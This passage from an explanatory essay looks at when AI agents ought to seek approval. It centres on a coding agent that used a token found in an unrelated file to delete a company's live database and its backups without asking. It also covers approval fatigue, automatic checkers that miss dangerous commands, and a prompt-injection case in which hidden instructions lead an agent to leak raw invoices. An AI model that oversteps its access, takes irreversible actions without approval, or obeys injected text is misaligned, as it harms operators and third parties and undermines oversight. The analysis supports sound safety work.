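The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, it was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When a login credential did not match, the agent searched for another and found a token (a password for programs) in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses at Railway, the company that hosted his data. The agent used it to send Railway one command, which deleted the storage volume that held the live database and its backups.

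The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who came to collect cars, and Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports that the outage lasted more than 30 hours. Railway recovered the data by Monday, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

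Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked whether the live system used the same volume, and should have asked first. This reply, which headlines called a confession, is weak evidence of what went on inside the model, because a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. But nobody disputes that the agent acted without anyone's approval.

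### What PocketOS had authorised and could have foreseen

Crane had authorised work in staging. The agent's standing instructions included a rule, which it quoted afterwards, against "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly requested them. The rule came close to prohibiting the deletion but did not literally cover it, because the agent sent an instruction to a cloud host, not a command to git, a program that tracks versions of code. Köbis and colleagues' ban on misreporting was narrow in the same way.

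Brinsa separates an agent's instructions from its access. PocketOS instructed the agent not to destroy things, but its files contained a token that let the agent do so.

Crane says nobody at PocketOS knew the token could delete anything. If so, he did not foresee this loss, and it would be hard to call him reckless. The written rules show that someone at Cursor or PocketOS had thought about agents running destructive commands, but apparently as a risk to the code, not to the customers' bookings.

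Foreseeability is more of a problem for Crane. He complains that every Railway token had unlimited power. Railway's account, reported by Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that narrower tokens existed and this one had the widest scope available, though the process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. Railway's documentation also warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups. A careful company would have kept a backup elsewhere and kept the token out of files the agent could read. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* criticises PocketOS for storing the token there, and Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reports that many people online blamed Crane.

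Railway and Anthropic also had reason to expect trouble. Railway gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but deletions made through its API took effect immediately. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which was online by late March, describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching for other tokens. It also warns of agents that mistake a shared resource for a test one. The PocketOS deletion involved both problems, so Anthropic, as the model's developer, had foreseen this type of accident more clearly than the operator had.

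Later operators have had more warning. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

### What approval does to responsibility

Suppose the agent had stopped and displayed this message: "This will permanently delete the live database and every backup stored with it." If Crane had read it and approved, he would have known that the loss was virtually certain, just as Bilal knew that his agent would lie. Approving an action after a clear warning moves an operator from negligence towards knowledge, because he now foresees a harm that was previously only foreseeable. If the agent had warned only that the volume might hold live data, approving the deletion without checking could have been reckless.

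If the message had been "Run volumeDelete? Proceed?", Crane would have learned that the agent wanted to run a command, but not that his customers would lose their bookings. Approving a command he did not understand might have been careless, but it would not have been a decision to destroy the database. A court that treated it as one would be attributing to him foresight he did not have.

Developers also have a selfish reason to write clear approval requests. On Hart and Honoré's account, a later choice can break the causal link only if it is free, deliberate and informed. If the agent had described the deletion accurately and Crane had approved it, the developer could argue that he made such a choice. The developer could not argue this if the request had been vague, because Crane's choice would not have been informed.

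An operator also cannot consent for a third party, however the agent words its request. Crane could accept a risk to his own files, but not on behalf of the rental firms or the people waiting at their counters. Their contracts with PocketOS, or the law of negligence, would still determine what the company owed them, and a clear warning would make Crane's position worse because they could prove he had known the risk. Likewise, if Andrew's agent had asked whether it could remove a stranger from the gym's waitlist, his "yes" would not have made it acceptable. If an act would take something from someone else, the agent should get that person's agreement or find another way.

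### A rule for when to ask

Asking about everything would make an agent useless. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) describes an earlier treatment of this trade-off by Eric Horvitz, a computer scientist who weighed the value of acting automatically against the cost of interrupting someone. A simple version needs four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the operator does not want the act.
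- *q* is the chance that the operator, if asked, will catch an unwanted act and refuse it.
- *L* is the loss to everyone, third parties included, if an unwanted act goes ahead.
- *c* is the cost of asking, which is mostly the operator's time.

If the agent acts without asking, the average loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the operator always bears the cost *c*, and the loss still occurs whenever the operator misses an unwanted act, which adds *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L*. Asking is better when

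*c* + *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* < *p* × *L*

which simplifies to

*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*

This is the Hand formula for a precaution that works only some of the time.

Suppose asking costs $2 and an attentive operator catches 80 per cent of unwanted acts. An agent wants to delete a storage volume to fix a login problem, and there is a one in five chance that the operator does not want this. If the loss would be $200,000, then *p* × *q* × *L* is 0.2 × 0.8 × $200,000, or $32,000. That is more than $2, so the agent should ask. It should ask even if the chance is only one in 10,000, because the result is still $16. If the agent instead wants to correct a spelling mistake in a code comment, the chance that the operator objects might be one in 50, and undoing the edit might cost $1. The result is then less than two cents, so the agent should make the correction without asking.

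The formula doesn't account for operators refusing acts that they would have wanted. If that happens often, asking has to prevent more harm to be worthwhile. But asking can save time. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's work at intermediate steps cut the time to finish a task by 13.54 per cent, and 81 per cent of participants preferred it. Catching a mistake early leaves less work to redo. An agent can also keep working after it asks. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents whose questions are waiting for the same person, and each agent can keep looking for the answer and withdraw its question if it finds one.

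The larger problem is that somebody has to estimate *p* and *L*. By its own account, the PocketOS agent mistook the volume for a test volume. An agent that believes a deletion can cost $5 at most has no reason to ask, even if it applies the formula correctly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) offers simpler tests, such as whether the act affects other people, whether it is new in this setting and how confident the agent is that it understood the request. It also says that irreversible acts always need approval. This fixed rule is cruder than the formula but safer, particularly if the host enforces it, because it does not depend on the agent's estimate. Crane wants hosts to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a reply to a text message.

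### Approval fatigue

An operator who sees dozens of requests a day will not read them all with the same care. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That rate alone is weak evidence of careless approval, since most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents, which is stronger evidence, though they may reject a plan because they want a better one, not because it is dangerous.

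Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Crane did. Some of the drop may also be because people who click without reading reach the fiftieth prompt sooner.

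The next table applies the formula to these figures, again assuming each request costs $2. It also includes an example with invented numbers, in which an agent installs an unfamiliar software package.

| Act | *p* | *L* | *p* × *q* × *L*, attentive operator (*q* = 0.8) | Early in a session (*q* = 0.17) | After 50 prompts (*q* = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the volume | 1 in 5 | $200,000 | $32,000, so ask | $6,800, so ask | $2,000, so ask |
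| Install the package | 1 in 100 | $500 | $4, so ask | $0.85, so don't ask | $0.25, so don't ask |
| Correct the spelling | 1 in 50 | $1 | $0.02, so don't ask | Under $0.01, so don't ask | Under $0.01, so don't ask |

Each unnecessary prompt therefore costs more than the time it takes to answer. If 50 prompts reduce *q* from 0.17 to 0.05 and the agent then asks about the deletion, the operator has lost $4,800 of protection, or $96 per prompt. If such a deletion comes up in only one session out of 100, the hidden cost is still nearly $1 per prompt, about half the visible cost of $2. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly concludes, from modelling without a human study, that a system that sends its reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) proposes giving agents a limited number of interruptions so that they save their questions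 for what matters.

The deletion row also shows that asking for confirmation can be worthwhile and still leave an operator badly exposed if it is the only safeguard. With *q* at 0.05, asking is worth a thousand times its cost, but the average remaining loss is $38,000.

It is often better to make the act reversible, which lowers *L*. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to commands sent by programs. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40 per cent involved data or secrets that nobody could fully recover. The way people reviewed the agent's actions contributed to the misuse in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the prompts lacked information people needed.

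Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes in a temporary area until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, the system needed less input from users and the agents succeeded just as often. But a file system can't undo sending an email or leaking a password, so an agent still has to ask before taking actions like these.

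Another option is to have a second AI model check the agent's commands. Anthropic's "auto mode" passes risky commands to such a model, which blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers. In August, Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team accounts. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruption. The checker did worse in Anthropic's earlier tests, missing 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. When it missed one, it had usually identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which would include the deletion at PocketOS.

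### What a good request contains

A poor request for approval of the PocketOS deletion might have read, "Fix credential mismatch by running volumeDelete on 3d2c42fb. Proceed? (Y/n)". The capital Y means that pressing Enter approves the deletion. A good request would have contained six pieces of information.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| The act | Delete storage volume 3d2c42fb at Railway, using a token found in an unrelated file |
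| Near-certain side effects | This also deletes the live database and every backup stored with it |
| Who is affected | All rental firms that use PocketOS, and their customers |
| Reversibility | Nobody may be able to undo this. The newest separate backup is three months old |
| Alternatives | Create a new credential for staging, which deletes nothing |
| Safe default | Nothing will happen unless you type "delete live database" |

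The request should include near-certain side effects because of the virtual-certainty test. An operator who reads about them and approves can no longer say that he foresaw only the repair. The request should leave out remote possibilities, because an operator can skip a list of twenty possible problems as easily as a command he doesn't understand.

Requiring such a request is useful partly because an agent that had gathered all this would probably not have proposed the deletion. The agent should also list in the request anything it has not checked. A line such as "Not checked: whether the live system uses this volume" might have been enough to prevent the deletion.

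In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much the content of a request matters. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the user had approved the recipient, and only the earlier steps show that the file contains the raw invoices.

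They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions, and compared four designs.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the act | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
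| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the study was too small to be sure. After statistical adjustment, the effect could have ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to four points more.

The best design raised *q* from 0.45 to about 0.76 and doubled the time each decision took. That increase in *q* is worth over $12,000 for the deletion but only about $1.54 for the software package, which is less than the extra $2 if the cost of asking also doubles. Agents should therefore save detailed requests for serious acts.

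Even with the short description, the volunteers did far better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, who caught fewer than one in seven dangerous commands from the prompts they were shown. But the volunteers had nothing to do except review requests, and half of those requests were unsafe. A programmer in the middle of a job may go weeks without seeing a dangerous request, much as Vasquez had driven her route many times without a crash.

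Hossain and colleagues take the facts in an approval request from an independent record of what the agent did, not from the agent's own description. At PocketOS that description would have been wrong, because the agent had mistaken the live volume for a test one. They also tie the approval to the exact act the operator reviewed, so an agent cannot get permission for one command and then run another.

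### Whether agents can tell when to ask

An agent also has to realise when it needs to ask. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured several pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks, then gave AI models a way to ask for them. In the programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the PocketOS agent, asked for 34.6 per cent of this information, and only about a quarter of its questions concerned a real gap. It completed 69.1 per cent of the programming tasks when it had all the information from the start, but 9.4 per cent when it had to ask.

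The benchmark tests whether a model detects missing information, which is not quite the same as detecting danger. The models tested are also several months old, and newer ones may well have improved, since Trinh and colleagues found that a smaller model became better at asking after training.

Better questions about the operator's goal might not have saved the database. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarification would raise success by about 15 percentage points on tasks with an unclear goal, but would do much less to stop agents from breaking constraints. Crane's goal was clear enough, but the agent needed to ask about its method and apparently saw no reason to.

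*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites a proof by Plaut and colleagues that, in their mathematical setting, agents have to keep asking at a steady rate or risk catastrophe, even after they have learned much of what their operators want. If that holds in practice, an agent will keep needing answers after its operator's attention has run out. The operator then needs safeguards that work without attention, such as access tokens with limited permissions and separate backups.

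### What developers and regulators require

Anthropic's constitution, which the company published in January 2026 and uses to train its models, comes close to the asking rule. It says that waiting for a person can waste a lot of time on long tasks, and encourages Claude to keep working or make its choices reversible where it can. But it calls for special caution before destructive acts, because a pause is most likely to be worth the delay then. The PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which came out after the constitution, and still did not pause, so the document cannot guarantee the behaviour it describes.

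Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, a model should work within an agreed scope that covers which side effects are acceptable and when to pause for approval. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator had three levels of protection. It asked before taking actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks.

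Anthropic's automatic checker has a rule that treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. In Information Age's account of the gym booking, Andrew asked whether the agent could move him up the waitlist, so an agent following that rule would have explained the flaw and left the stranger's place alone.

Singapore's government released its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) describes it as apparently the only formal framework dedicated to such systems at the time of writing. The voluntary framework advises organisations to decide in advance which acts need a person's approval, especially high-stakes or irreversible ones, to make approval requests easy to understand, and to check that human oversight keeps working. The last step amounts to measuring *q*, which most approval systems neglect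 to do.

Payment companies need to prove what a customer agreed to, so they have developed more exact methods. Under the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, a shopper who is present puts a digital signature on a "mandate" listing the items and the price. A shopper who will be absent signs a different mandate beforehand, with limits such as a maximum price. The signed record ties the approval to a particular purchase, as Hossain and colleagues recommend. A mandate signed in advance is less informative, because the shopper agrees to a range of purchases without seeing the one the agent will make.

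Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, covers agents that consumers use for shopping, managing accounts and similar tasks. *AI AGENT Act*, his office's summary of the June draft, says that agents would have to act in the user's best interest and make clear to websites that they have valid authorisation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine adds that they would have to follow instructions, avoid foreseeable harm and keep records that others can audit. A federal standards body would also identify ways for users to give, limit and withdraw consent. Neither summary lists a duty to ask before a high-stakes act, but a duty to avoid foreseeable harm might sometimes require it, since an agent that deletes data without asking ignores an obvious precaution.

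The bill also does not settle who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive booking than expected.

An older American rule already gives businesses a reason to include a confirmation step. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, covers mistakes individuals make when dealing with another party's automated system. Suppose a passenger means to buy one ticket from Gita's ferry company but types 11. If the company's agent gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, she can cancel its effect. She must tell the company promptly, follow its reasonable instructions for returning the tickets, and not have benefited from them. The company cannot remove this right in its terms. If its agent had displayed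 "11 tickets, $440. Is this right?" and she had confirmed, she could not rely on the rule.

The rule gives less help to people whose own agents make the mistake. The statute covers errors made by the individual, and if the passenger had asked for one ticket and her agent had ordered 11, the error would not obviously be hers. The statute would not have helped PocketOS, because a company is not an individual.

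### Whether confirmation only shifts the blame

Critics can reasonably say that all this protects developers more than anyone else. The agent asks, a tired operator clicks "yes", and the developer has a record that the operator approved the action. That would make the operator a moral crumple zone, like the supervisors Elish describes.

The criticism is right about many existing prompts. A developer that knows its users catch only 5 per cent of dangerous commands cannot honestly call those users its safeguard. Its own figures are evidence that it foresaw the failure, and a court hearing a negligence claim could ask why it relied on a precaution it knew to be weak. An approval should count against the operator only to the extent that the request gave him the relevant facts, enough time to consider them and a real power to refuse. Crane's click on "Proceed?" would have failed this test because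 the prompt would not have given him the relevant facts.

But asking for confirmation can also prevent the harm, and then there is no blame to shift. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers refused about three-quarters of the unsafe requests when they could see the consequences. Crane would surely have refused too if the agent had told him it was about to delete his customers' bookings.

Companies can also test whether their reviewers are checking an agent's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether people catch them. It also recommends moving reviewers between tasks before they tire, and not assigning approval to anyone who benefits from a "yes". These measures cost money, and the planted errors may show that the approval step hardly works. The company would then have to fix the step or stop relying on it, because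 anyone injured later could use the test results to show what the company knew.

Replacing the operator's review with an automatic checker shifts responsibility toward the developer. Under auto mode, an operator may never see the command that causes the damage, so he does not foresee it, although he can still be negligent for giving the agent too much access. The developer runs the checker and knows roughly how often it fails, though not which harmful command it will miss. That puts the developer in much the same position as Selbst's doctor with the diagnostic system, except that the developer can improve the checker and make it pause for a person's approval before the few acts that nobody can undo.
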